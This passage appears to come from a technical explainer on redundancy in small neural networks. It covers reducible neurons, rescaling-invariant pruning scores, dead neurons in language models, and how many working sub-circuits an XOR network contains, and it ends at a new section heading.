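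At least one neuron j must have a nonzero cⱼ, since otherwise c₀ would have to be zero too. We can then solve for hⱼ, delete neuron j and make two adjustments:

- change every other outgoing weight vₖ to vₖ − vⱼcₖ/cⱼ
- change the output bias d to d − vⱼc₀/cⱼ

The outputs on all n inputs stay exactly the same, and no incoming weight changes. If we choose the neuron with the largest cⱼ in absolute value, no other outgoing weight changes by more than the size of vⱼ. Repeating the procedure always reduces the hidden layer to at most n − 1 neurons.

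For XOR, n is 4, so any network with four or more hidden neurons can lose one. As an example, take four neurons that output exactly 0 or 1. OR and AND switch on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5 and 1.5, and A and B switch on when x₁ and x₂ respectively exceed 0.5. Let

logit = 20·OR − 30·AND + 5·A + 5·B − 10.

| Input | OR | AND | A | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
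| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −10 |

On every row, OR + AND = A + B. If we delete A and substitute OR + AND − B, the logit becomes 25·OR − 25·AND − 10. The weight on B is now zero, so we can delete B too, which leaves two neurons. If we delete OR instead, the logit becomes 25·A + 25·B − 50·AND − 10. None of the three remaining neurons can then be removed exactly, because their outputs and the constant are linearly independent. Both networks reproduce the logits in the table, but deleting OR first leaves one more neuron than necessary.

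The three networks also give different outputs on inputs other than the four. At (0.4, 0.4), only OR is active, and the original network's logit is 10. The two-neuron version gives 15, and the three-neuron version gives −10, which changes the classification.

The three-neuron networks in the XOR experiment fall just below the threshold. With four inputs, the three neurons' lists of outputs and the constant list are usually linearly independent, so deleting a neuron usually changes the logits however we adjust the other outgoing weights. The experimenters could often delete one anyway, because they only needed to preserve the sign of each logit. The guarantee has little practical value for large datasets, because with a million examples it applies only to layers with at least a million neurons.

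### Necessary neurons in a network that is too large

The evenly split OR neurons showed that a network can be larger than necessary even if removing any one of its neurons changes the function. This can also happen without duplicate neurons. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) calls a set of neurons necessary if deleting it changes the function, and describes a network in which every non-empty set of hidden neurons is necessary, even though a smaller network computes the same function.

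Wurm's network has two hidden neurons and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Removing the first neuron makes the output zero for all positive inputs, removing the second makes it zero for all negative inputs, and removing both makes it zero everywhere. Every nonempty set of hidden neurons is therefore necessary, since removing it changes the function. But if the network may also contain identity units, which pass on their weighted input unchanged, a direct connection from the input to an identity output computes x with no hidden neurons.

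The smallest number of hidden neurons needed to compute the function f(x) = x depends on which components the network may use. If every hidden neuron must be a ReLU and the input has no direct connection to the output, the minimum is two, because a network with one ReLU neuron is constant on at least one side of its bend.

The six-neuron ReLU network shows that the gap doesn't depend on identity units. Each neuron adds a positive amount on some inputs and never subtracts, so deleting any group of neurons lowers the output for some inputs. All six are necessary by Wurm's definition, but three ReLU neurons with larger outgoing weights compute the same function.

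Finding the smallest ReLU network is also much harder in general than it is for tanh networks. Wurm shows that even deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is co-NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Deep ReLU networks can be smallest and still have free weights

An irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer has no continuous freedom in its weights, since only reordering neurons and flipping signs preserve its function. Grillo and Montúfar prove that some deep ReLU networks have continuous freedom beyond the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, even when they are as small as possible.

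The theorem covers networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer including the input and output, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. For each such architecture, there is a region of weight space with positive volume where no network of the same depth can compute the same function with fewer neurons in at least one layer and no more in the others. Yet throughout this region, the weights can change continuously without changing the function, in ways that rescaling cannot produce.

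The freedom comes from two neurons in the last hidden layer that never switch off. The outputs of the previous ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron with positive incoming weights and a positive bias is always active and passes on its weighted sum. Suppose one network output uses such a neuron, p, and another output uses a second one, q. We can replace p with a neuron that computes p + 0.1q, and subtract 0.1q at the output that uses p. Both outputs stay the same. The output weights can undo any small invertible mixing of the two neurons in the same way. A mixing has four adjustable numbers, two of which only rescale the neurons, so two degrees of freedom remain beyond rescaling.

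One neuron could not replace the pair directly, because it would send multiples of the same quantity to both outputs, which need different quantities. Grillo and Montúfar rule out every other smaller design by comparing dimensions. The free directions reduce the dimension of the family of functions by two, while removing a neuron reduces it by at least three. Nearly every function in the family therefore requires all the neurons.

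Grillo and Montúfar prove that the same architectures also have regions of weight space where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling, whenever the input and every hidden layer have at least two units. How much of weight space each kind of region occupies is an open question. A flat direction in the loss therefore doesn't prove that a neuron can be removed without changing the function.

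Checking a deep ReLU network one layer at a time can also miss redundancy. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), all the symmetries of tanh networks act within single layers, whereas those of ReLU networks can span many layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks whose weights can all be recovered from the functions of each pair of neighbouring layers, but not from the function of the whole network.

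Such hidden symmetries may be common in deep networks. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) reports experiments suggesting that the probability that a network with random initial weights has none falls towards zero as the network gets deeper, and rises towards one as the layers and the input get wider.

### How likely is exact redundancy?

Sussmann's conditions are exact equations, so a network with random weights satisfies them with probability zero (the reducible networks have measure zero). The three-neuron XOR networks therefore probably had rank 3, even those that could lose a neuron without a change in classification.

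Deep ReLU networks are an exception. If a neuron receives its inputs from another ReLU layer and has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it outputs zero on every input and we can delete it. Its output stays zero under small changes to its weights. If the n incoming weights and the bias are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they are all negative with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or one in eight for a neuron with two inputs.

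Training also does not choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour reducible networks because they are simple solutions. Training can reach a reducible network exactly in at least two ways. In experiments by Mehta and colleagues, a strong penalty on the weights produced a minimum at which three of six hidden neurons had only zero weights. If two neurons start with identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, ordinary gradient descent updates them identically, so they remain duplicates throughout training.

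Ordinary training from random initial weights is more likely to end near a reducible network than exactly at one. Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2021 study in which Casper and colleagues found many neurons with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks. Removing or merging these neurons, using steps much like Sussmann's, had little effect on performance. This shows that smaller networks could perform nearly as well, but it doesn't show that the trained weights were close to those of an exactly reducible network. Farrugia-Roberts measures that closeness by the "proximate rank".

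## Do small weights or low activity show that a neuron is unused?

Deleting neurons one at a time and rerunning the network is slow when a model has millions of them, so engineers often rank neurons by signs of disuse that are faster to measure. The usual signs are weights close to zero and an output that is mostly zero. A neuron contributes nothing if its outgoing weights are all exactly zero or if it outputs zero on every possible input. Small weights, or zero output on just the inputs tested, are much weaker evidence that a neuron is unused.

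### Small weights in ReLU neurons

A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 100 contributes the same output as one with both weights equal to 1, because 100·ReLU(0.01x) equals ReLU(x) for every input x. No test of the network's outputs can therefore distinguish the two. More generally, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called rescaling symmetry. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) shows that the function of a single neuron with a bias, u·ReLU(vx + w) with positive u, depends only on the products uv and uw.

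The repair in the XOR experiment, which doubled the weight on a surviving duplicate, was a different kind of rescaling. It changed the damaged network's function, whereas the symmetry involves no deletion and leaves the function unchanged.

Tanh and sigmoid neurons lack the symmetry because their outputs level off. At x = 0.1, 100·tanh(0.01x) and tanh(x) are both about 0.10, since tanh is almost a straight line near zero, but at x = 3 they are 3.00 and 0.995. A small incoming weight therefore means that a tanh neuron's response is nearly linear or nearly constant over ordinary inputs. The neuron may still be in use, because a large outgoing weight can turn that response into a large contribution.

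### Scores that survive rescaling

A score for ranking ReLU neurons should give the same value to two versions of the same neuron. The table compares the two versions at x = 2. In the table, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the sum that the neuron feeds into.

| Quantity | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 0.01 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's output | 2 | 0.02 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 2 | 2 |
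| Incoming weight × outgoing weight | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for the outgoing weight | 2g | 0.02g |
| Outgoing weight × its gradient | 2g | 2g |

The product of the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which Frankle and Carbin used to prune their XOR networks, is the simplest score that stays the same when the incoming weights are multiplied by λ and the outgoing weights are divided by λ. Weight times gradient also stays the same, because a weight that is λ times larger has a gradient λ times smaller.

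However, weight times gradient cannot distinguish essential weights from useless ones at an exact minimum of the loss, because the average gradient there is zero for every weight. If training also penalises the squared size of the weights, then at the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the gradient of the loss exactly offsets that of the penalty. The loss gradient is therefore proportional to the weight, and the score ranks weights by raw size. Computing the score separately for each input and averaging the squares prevents gradients from different inputs from cancelling.

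Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, propose scoring each weight by the paths that use it. They multiply the absolute weights along each path from an input or a bias to an output, then add up the products for all paths that include the weight. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one factor in each path through it by λ and divides another by λ, so the products stay the same. Setting a group of weights to zero changes the output by at most the sum of their scores, multiplied by the largest absolute input value or by 1, whichever is greater.

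Gonon and colleagues tested the score on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They trained it on the ImageNet photo collection, then set a share of the individual weights to zero. They returned the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. In some runs, before setting any weights to zero, they rescaled the trained network at random, using factors of 1, 128 and 4,096, without changing its function. The unpruned network classified 67.7% of test images correctly.

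| Weights removed | Path score, with or without rescaling | Raw size | Raw size after random rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

The last column shows that raw size can fail badly after rescaling, even though each neuron's contribution to the output is unchanged. But nobody rescales a network like this in practice, and without rescaling, raw size did slightly better than the path score. Ordinary training apparently leaves weights on scales comparable enough for size to be useful. Because the networks were retrained after pruning, the results are also weak evidence about which weights the original network was using.

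A neuron with a low path score can have only a small effect on the output, but a high score does not prove that the neuron is used. For example, the neuron ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 30), added to an XOR network with an outgoing weight of 5, has a path score of (10 + 10 + 30)·5 = 250, yet it outputs zero on all four binary inputs. In the two-neuron ReLU network for XOR, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a path score of only (1 + 1 + 1)·2 = 6, but the network no longer computes XOR without it.

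### How weight decay affects splitting

Weight decay may be one reason trained weights have comparable scales. It is a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and in its simplest form it is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Let W be the size of a neuron's incoming weights (the square root of their summed squares, including the bias) and V the size of its outgoing weight. If a ReLU neuron is rescaled by multiplying W by λ and dividing V by λ, its penalty becomes λ²W² + V²/λ². The penalty is lowest, at 2WV, when the two terms are equal. Weight decay therefore favours the neuron with weights 1 and 1, whose penalty is 2, over the version with weights 0.01 and 100, whose penalty is just over 10,000.

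Once the weights are balanced, splitting a ReLU neuron adds nothing to the penalty. If one copy supplies a share s of the contribution and the other supplies 1 − s, their penalties are 2WV·s and 2WV·(1 − s), which add up to 2WV. Splitting the neuron with weights 1 and 1 evenly gives two copies whose weights are all about 0.71, and the total penalty is still 2. Weight decay therefore does not favour merging duplicated ReLU neurons.

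Sigmoid and tanh neurons have to keep their incoming weights when they split, because smaller ones would change the shape of the response. If W is the size of the incoming weights and V the size of the outgoing weights, a single neuron has a penalty of W² + V², and two equal copies have 2W² + V²/2. Splitting the neuron in two therefore lowers the penalty when W² is less than V²/2. With W = 2 and V = 6, the penalty is 40 for one neuron, 26 for two copies, 24 for three and 25 for four. The number of copies with the lowest penalty is close to V/W.

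Splitting the OR neuron in the XOR network with weights of 20 would raise the penalty from 1,300 to 2,000, because a second set of incoming weights adds W² = 900 and dividing the outgoing weight evenly saves only V²/2 = 200. If two copies already exist, though, weight decay favours equal outgoing weights, since two numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. Neither OR copy passed bare removal when the outgoing weight was split evenly.

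None of the scores above accounts for a contribution split across several neurons. Suppose ten identical ReLU neurons each score 1 and together contribute 10, while a neuron that computes something else scores 3. A ranking puts all ten copies below the single neuron. Pruning the ten lowest scorers would remove the largest contribution in the layer, although nine of the copies could be removed without changing the network's output if their outgoing weights were added to the tenth's. A low score can mean a small contribution or a small share of a large one, and telling which requires comparing neurons with each other.

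### How close is a network to a smaller one?

Proximate rank makes that comparison. Farrugia-Roberts defines it for tanh networks with one hidden layer as the lowest rank of any network whose weights and biases each differ from the trained ones by at most ε. A greedy procedure gives an upper bound by loosening the three stages of exact compression:

1. Drop neurons whose incoming weight is within ε of zero.
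2. Go through the remaining neurons in order, after flipping signs so that every incoming weight is positive. Put each one in an existing group if its incoming weight and bias are both within ε of those of the group's first member. Otherwise start a new group with it.
3. Drop any group whose outgoing weights add up to at most ε times the number of neurons in it, ignoring the sign of the total.

The number of groups left is the bound. With ε = 0.1, consider these four neurons:

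| Neuron | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.08 | 0.45 | −2.9 |
| C | 0.05 | 2.00 | 7.0 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The exact rank is 4. The procedure drops C, whose output is almost constant, and groups A with B. Their outgoing weights add up to 0.1, below the limit of 0.2, so the procedure drops them too. Only D is left, and the bound is 1. D has the smallest outgoing weight of the four, so a ranking by outgoing weight would have deleted it first.

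The procedure can overestimate the proximate rank. If three neurons have equal biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, it starts a group at 1.0, adds 1.1 and puts 1.2 in a second group, although a single group centred on 1.1 would cover all three. Finding the fewest groups is equivalent to covering points in a plane with as few equal squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. However, the proof relies on specially constructed networks, and Farrugia-Roberts expects that trained ones may be much easier. Even without the exact rank, a low upper bound is enough to show that a smaller network lies nearby.

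A network with a high proximate rank may still have neurons it doesn't need, because two networks with very different weights can compute similar functions, and practical compression often has to preserve the output only on certain inputs. A small change in weights can also cause a large change in the function. If C's outgoing weight were 7,000 instead of 7, setting its incoming weight to zero would change the weights by the same small amount, but it would change the output at x = 10 by about 158.

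In ReLU networks, the distance depends on how the weights are scaled. We can divide every outgoing weight by a number large enough to bring it below ε, and multiply the incoming weights and biases to match, without changing the function. Setting all the outgoing weights to zero is then a step of at most ε, so the proximate rank is zero. To avoid this, one could first rescale each hidden neuron so that the absolute values of its incoming weights and bias add up to 1, a normalisation that Gonon and colleagues use. They also define a distance between two networks that is unaffected by such rescaling, by adding up the differences between the networks' path products.

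### Silent, dead and dormant neurons

How often a ReLU neuron fires (outputs something above zero) has an advantage over the size of its weights as a guide to whether it is unused, because rescaling by a positive number cannot change whether it fires. But in language models, it is normal for a neuron not to fire on any one token (a word or piece of a word). *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of the neuron outputs in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, are zero. Which neurons output zero also changes from token to token. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), which treats small outputs as zero, it was hard to find neurons that stayed active throughout a long text even when only 10% of outputs were zeroed.

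Researchers call a neuron dead if it never fires anywhere in a body of text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens through the OPT family of ReLU models. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The layers with many dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Those layers also contained some neurons that fired only for variants of one word and others that fired only at the first few positions in a text. Voita and colleagues point out that the dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in their sample.

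A sample can put an upper limit on how often such patterns occur. If a neuron stays silent on n independent tokens, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 3 in n. For 20 million tokens, that is one in 6.7 million, but neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real limit is looser. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) counted a neuron as dead if it did not fire during one training step of about a million tokens. A neuron that fires on average three times per million tokens could be counted as dead in one step, yet it would fire about 90,000 times over the paper's training run of 30 billion tokens.

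The window matters for the same reason in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that counting dead neurons in single batches is noisy, because neurons for rare meanings often look dead. It uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens and measures the share of neurons silent in one window that fire in the next.

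The kind of text used to test a unit matters as well as the amount. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues set the output of single attention heads in Llama-2-7B to zero. One head was dormant on Wikipedia text, and removing it there left the loss unchanged, so someone who tested only on Wikipedia would have called it unused. Removing the same head could have a different effect on the loss for code from GitHub.

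In many current models, a neuron cannot be dead for every conceivable input unless its incoming weights are all zero. The feed-forward neurons that Cetin and colleagues study have no bias, so reversing the signs of all the inputs turns a negative weighted sum into a positive one. If such a neuron has nonzero weights but is always silent, that is because the earlier layers never produce an input that activates it. New kinds of text, or further training of the earlier layers, could change that.

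### Why neurons die, and whether it matters

Unused neurons sometimes do have tiny weights. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU language model with 1.5 billion parameters and found many neurons whose incoming weights were less than a thousandth of the average size. They call these neurons dead. A neuron that never fires receives no error signal, so only weight decay still changes its weights, which probably explains why they became so small. Because of the rescaling symmetry, a useful neuron could in principle have incoming weights this small, but its outgoing weights would have to be enormous, and weight decay works against that.

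The tiny weights disappeared when Lomeli and colleagues trained the model mostly with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that still passes an error signal for negative inputs, and switched to ReLU for the last part of training. They think this explains why their method produced better ReLU models. At 1.5 billion parameters, their best model that switched to ReLU had a loss of 2.138 on new text, compared with 2.161 for the model trained with ReLU throughout. The dead neurons did nothing in the model that had them, but a model that used them might have had a slightly lower loss.

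Cetin and colleagues found less harm. They trained a model of the same size with a penalty on neuron activity, and on average only 29 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer fired on a given token. More than 30% of the neurons were dead, yet average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, almost the same as the 46.4% of a model without the penalty. When they revived dead neurons during training by adding random noise to their incoming weights, accuracy rose to 46.6%, but the loss did not improve (2.298 instead of 2.297).

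Activity counts also overrate neurons that fire all the time with a nearly constant output. Mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's output with its average, can often remove these neurons. The average squared change this causes in the next layer's input is v² times the variance of the neuron's output, where v is the outgoing weight. Rescaling does not affect this product. Variance alone is not enough to tell whether a neuron can be removed, because a neuron whose output varies between 0.99 and 1.01 can be safe to replace when v is 3 and essential when v is 300.

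### Choosing neurons from their activity patterns

All these measures judge one neuron at a time. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, choose a whole set of neurons together, using only their activity and neither the loss nor the correct answers. The method has four steps:

1. For each input in the dataset, record whether each neuron's output is positive or negative. This gives a pattern of signs, and p is the share of inputs that produce it.
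2. Choose a set of neurons to keep. Patterns that differ only in the discarded neurons now look the same.
3. Divide the total share of each group of merged patterns equally among its members, which gives each pattern an estimated share q. The mapping entropy is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all patterns.
4. Among all sets of the same size, keep the one with the lowest mapping entropy.

XOR shows how the method can avoid keeping duplicates. Suppose a layer has two copies of OR and one AND neuron, and count "off" as negative. The four binary inputs produce three patterns: all off for (0, 0), with a share of 1/4; both ORs on for the two mixed inputs, with a share of 1/2; and all on for (1, 1), with a share of 1/4. Keeping one OR and the AND merges no patterns, so the mapping entropy is zero. Keeping both ORs merges the last two patterns, which each get an estimated share of 3/8, and the mapping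 entropy is about 0.04. The method therefore picks one OR and the AND, which together can compute XOR.

It would not do so reliably on a different dataset. If the three patterns were equally common, dividing the merged share equally would reproduce the true shares, and the useless pair of ORs would also have a mapping entropy of zero. The measure detects only uneven frequencies that the smaller set cannot reproduce, so it can miss some lost distinctions.

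Mele and colleagues first tested the method on networks where they knew which neurons it should select. They built a layer of 10 neurons from exact copies of two originals, and another of 25 from exact copies of five. The method selected one copy of each original. In trained networks of the same sizes, whose neurons were close but imperfect copies, the selection represented the originals equally only once it included 4 neurons in the layer of 10 and 15 in the layer of 25. Slight differences between copies count as information even when they hardly affect the output.

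Mele and colleagues then pruned networks with 30 hidden neurons. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the selected sets of 3 to 12 neurons usually performed well above the average random set of the same size. The advantage faded for larger sets. They did not compare the method with scores based on weights or gradients. They also held the outgoing weights fixed during training. The method ignores these weights and could select a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, so it is unclear how well it works when they vary.

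In a second task, with artificial data, the 30 neurons formed two groups of 15 during training. Neurons in the first group responded to a small stretch of the input, and those in the second to a wave-like pattern across all of it. Either group could separate the two classes without the other if the experimenters readjusted the output bias, so each group was spare as long as the other remained. Early in training, the method selected almost only neurons from the first group, but by the end, sets of ten or more came almost entirely from the second.

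## How many working sub-circuits does one small network contain?

The network with two groups of 15 neurons contained at least two working sub-circuits, because either group could separate the classes once the experimenters readjusted the output bias. Much smaller networks can contain far more. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained miniature networks on Boolean functions such as XOR and searched them exhaustively for working sub-circuits. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 sub-circuits classified all four inputs correctly.

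### What the search counted

Two sub-circuits in this search can use the same neurons but different connections. The network has 6 connections from the inputs to the first hidden layer, 9 between the hidden layers and 3 to the output. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep or cut these 18 connections, although many of them keep connections that no longer lead to the output.

The test used bare removal and the lenient standard, so a sub-circuit passed if it gave all four correct answers with its trained weights. Of the sub-circuits tested, 85 passed. At least that many would pass with compensated removal, but fewer might pass the strict standard.

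Méloux and colleagues also searched a small part of a network trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits. This too is a lower bound for the whole network, because any circuit that can replace that part still works when joined to the rest.

### Hundreds of readings for one sub-circuit

A sub-circuit shows where a computation happens but not what each neuron in it computes, so Méloux and colleagues also counted the ways to interpret each sub-circuit as a set of logic gates. The 85 sub-circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

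One neuron can be interpreted as several different logic gates because its outputs are real numbers, and the analyst has to choose which count as 0 and which as 1. For example, suppose two sigmoid neurons, A and B, have the outputs below, and the logit is 20A − 30B − 1.5.

| Input | A | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.5 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | +1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.62 | −1.1 |

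Neuron A computes OR with a cutoff of 0.3 and AND with a cutoff of 0.8. Neuron B computes OR with a cutoff of 0.2 and AND with a cutoff of 0.5. They can't both be read as OR, because (0, 1) and (1, 1) would then produce the same pair of bits but need different answers. The two consistent readings are A as OR and B as AND, or the reverse. If a high output may also stand for 0, each neuron's labels can be flipped independently, which gives eight readings.

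A stricter test matches an algorithm's variables to neurons, replaces one neuron's output with its value from a run on another input, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. For example, suppose the network runs on (0, 0) but A takes its value from (1, 1). The logit becomes 19 − 3 − 1.5 = 14.5, so the network outputs 1. If A is OR and B is AND, the algorithm has OR on and AND off, which also gives 1. If A is AND and B is OR, it has AND on and OR off, which gives 0. The swap therefore rules out the second reading, although both fit the original four runs. The first reading predicts the output correctly for every such swap.

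Méloux and colleagues used this stricter test when they started from an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that implements it. They still found several incompatible explanations of the same network.

### Many sub-circuits, few minimal ones

One of the 85 sub-circuits may contain another, or differ from it only by an idle connection, which makes no difference to the classifications, so two sub-circuits are not necessarily rival explanations. A hand-built network with the same two hidden layers of three neurons shows how much this can inflate a count. Its first hidden layer has an OR neuron, an AND neuron and a spare neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Each neuron in the second layer computes XOR as σ(20·OR − 20·AND − 10) and feeds the output with a weight of 20. The output bias is −10, so any one of the three XOR neurons is enough to produce the correct classifications.

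In a working sub-circuit, each second-layer neuron has six possible settings:

- It is absent (one setting).
- It computes XOR, with or without the idle connection from the spare neuron (two settings).
- It has lost its connection from OR and always outputs roughly zero, with incoming connections from AND, the spare neuron or both (three settings).

At least one of the three neurons must compute XOR, which gives 6³ − 4³ = 152 combinations. The spare neuron is included in 133 of them, where it can receive either input or both, so there are 19 + 3·133 = 418 working sub-circuits. Only the three with a single XOR copy and no idle parts are deletion-minimal.

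The 85 sub-circuits could likewise be a few minimal ones and many padded versions of them, so the figure does not measure how many separate mechanisms the network has. A complete list makes the padding easy to find. A sub-circuit is deletion-minimal if deleting any one of its connections and trimming any loose ends always leaves something that is not on the list. Checking this for 85 sub-circuits with at most 18 connections each takes no more than 1,530 look-ups.

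### Why some networks contain only one

The number of working sub-circuits also depends on the margins. Suppose we change only the weight from each XOR copy to the output in the hand-built network and keep the bias at −10.

| Weight of each copy | Logit on the mixed inputs with 3, 2 and 1 copies | Sets of copies that work | Deletion-minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50, 30, 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 11, 4, −3 | 4 | 3 |
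| 4 | 2, −2, −6 | 1 | 1 |

The three copies compute the same function in every row. With a weight of 4, the network needs all three, just as the one-layer network needed both of its evenly split OR neurons.

That one-layer network has nine connections, and of the 512 ways to keep or cut them, only keeping them all works. If either OR neuron loses an input, the logit on one of the mixed inputs falls just below zero, and if the AND neuron loses an input, it never switches on. A network can therefore have a single working sub-circuit, which does not conflict with the 85 that Méloux and colleagues found in a different network. Their network also had a second hidden layer, which gives each first-layer neuron three routes to the output instead of one.

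Counting connections makes a further difference, because a network can have idle connections even when it needs every neuron. Take the one-layer network

- A = σ(20x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 10)
- B = σ(0.3x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)
- AND = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)
- logit = 10·A + 10·B − 20·AND − 5

Deleting any of the network's three neurons causes an error, but we can cut either or both of the two weights of 0.3 without causing one. The network therefore has four working sub-circuits, depending on which of these weights we keep, and all four use the same three neurons. We would find nothing to remove if we tested only neuron deletions, as in the test that about 70% of the three-neuron XOR networks passed.

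### What makes the number grow

Layer width has the clearest effect. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, probably because more gates use more of the network. But neither this nor longer training nor added noise produced a unique explanation.

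*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, systematically varied such conditions in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers again led to many more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. Two such methods were L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and tends to push some of them to exactly zero, and orthogonalisation, which pushes weight vectors towards right angles so that they overlap less.

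Idle connections may help explain the weak effect of L1. Removing a connection whose weight is zero doesn't change what the network computes, so each such connection can double the raw count of sub-circuits, even though the L1 penalty has made the network simpler.

In the workshop study, task complexity strongly predicted how many circuits a network contained. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. The hand-built network suggests how both can happen, since a short pathway leaves more of the network idle and every idle part adds variants of the same circuit. A high count on an easy task may therefore mean that the network has one mechanism and many unused parts.

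Larger models could also contain a variety of working circuits for reasons other than idle parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a language model has so many candidate circuits that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same output, and that these circuits make identical predictions because the top-scoring output leads the others by a finite margin.

### Choosing between two candidates

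If many sub-circuits pass the same test, a harder test might single one out. A series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?", whose fourth part is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, tries this on a small XOR network with two hidden layers of tanh neurons. The researchers first compared sets of neurons, keeping all the connections between them. Several sets gave the correct answer on all four inputs. Many of these sets were not nested, so the variety did not come only from adding spare neurons to smaller sets. Choosing the set with the fewest connections did not single one out, because different sub-circuits tied. The two leading candidates were #34 and #44.

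When the researchers added small amounts of random noise to the four inputs, every sub-circuit began to diverge from the full network. On (0, 0), the logits of #44 appeared to follow the full network's more closely than those of #34, but #34 gave the same classification as the full network more often, so the test did not settle which was better.

**Unusual inputs.** Next they moved the inputs far from the training data, for example by replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10). This did not separate #34 from #44 either. Both stayed fairly close to the full network, which had learned from noisy inputs and so had a sensible boundary between the classes. In a second network trained with almost no noise, the sub-circuits behaved very differently away from the four inputs, but the two tests ranked them differently, with #44 better than #47 under noise and worse on unusual inputs. Some sub-circuits were more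 accurate than the full network under noise, so accuracy is a poor measure of how closely a sub-circuit matches the network.

Each neuron in a sub-circuit also exists in the full network, so the researchers could intervene by setting it to the same value in both and comparing how the outputs changed. With values from the neuron's normal range, sub-circuit #34 followed the full network slightly more closely than #44. With extreme values, most sub-circuits passed this test, probably because tanh levels off and hides any differences.

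**Interventions outside the sub-circuit.** If a sub-circuit fully explains the behaviour, changing the neurons outside it should have little effect on the full network's answer. Both candidates passed this test when those neurons took normal values, but every sub-circuit failed when they took extreme ones. Averaged over all four kinds of intervention, #34 did better, but the researchers did not consider the difference decisive. Neurons outside a sub-circuit can therefore still affect the answer, but only at values the network may never produce on its own.

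The last set of tests was counterfactual and used pairs of inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted". The researchers ran the network on one input of each pair while copying in values from its run on the other. They treated the whole sub-circuit as one component and everything else as its environment.

| Score | Values copied in | Result if the sub-circuit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The sub-circuit's clean values, into the corrupted run | The clean answer returns |
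| Necessity | The sub-circuit's corrupted values, into the clean run | The clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | The environment's clean values, into the corrupted run | The clean answer does not return |
| Independence | The environment's corrupted values, into the clean run | The clean answer survives |

Several sub-circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only #34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence, so the role of the environment (the rest of the network) distinguished it from the others. But both scores can favour larger sub-circuits. The whole network has no environment and passes both automatically, so a high score has to be weighed against size.

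Even this choice settled only which neurons to include. When the researchers returned to the connections, all the leading versions of #34 scored the same. This may be unavoidable with tests that copy neuron outputs, since versions with the same neurons require the same swaps. They concluded that they might have to examine the weights directly.

### Why enumeration does not scale

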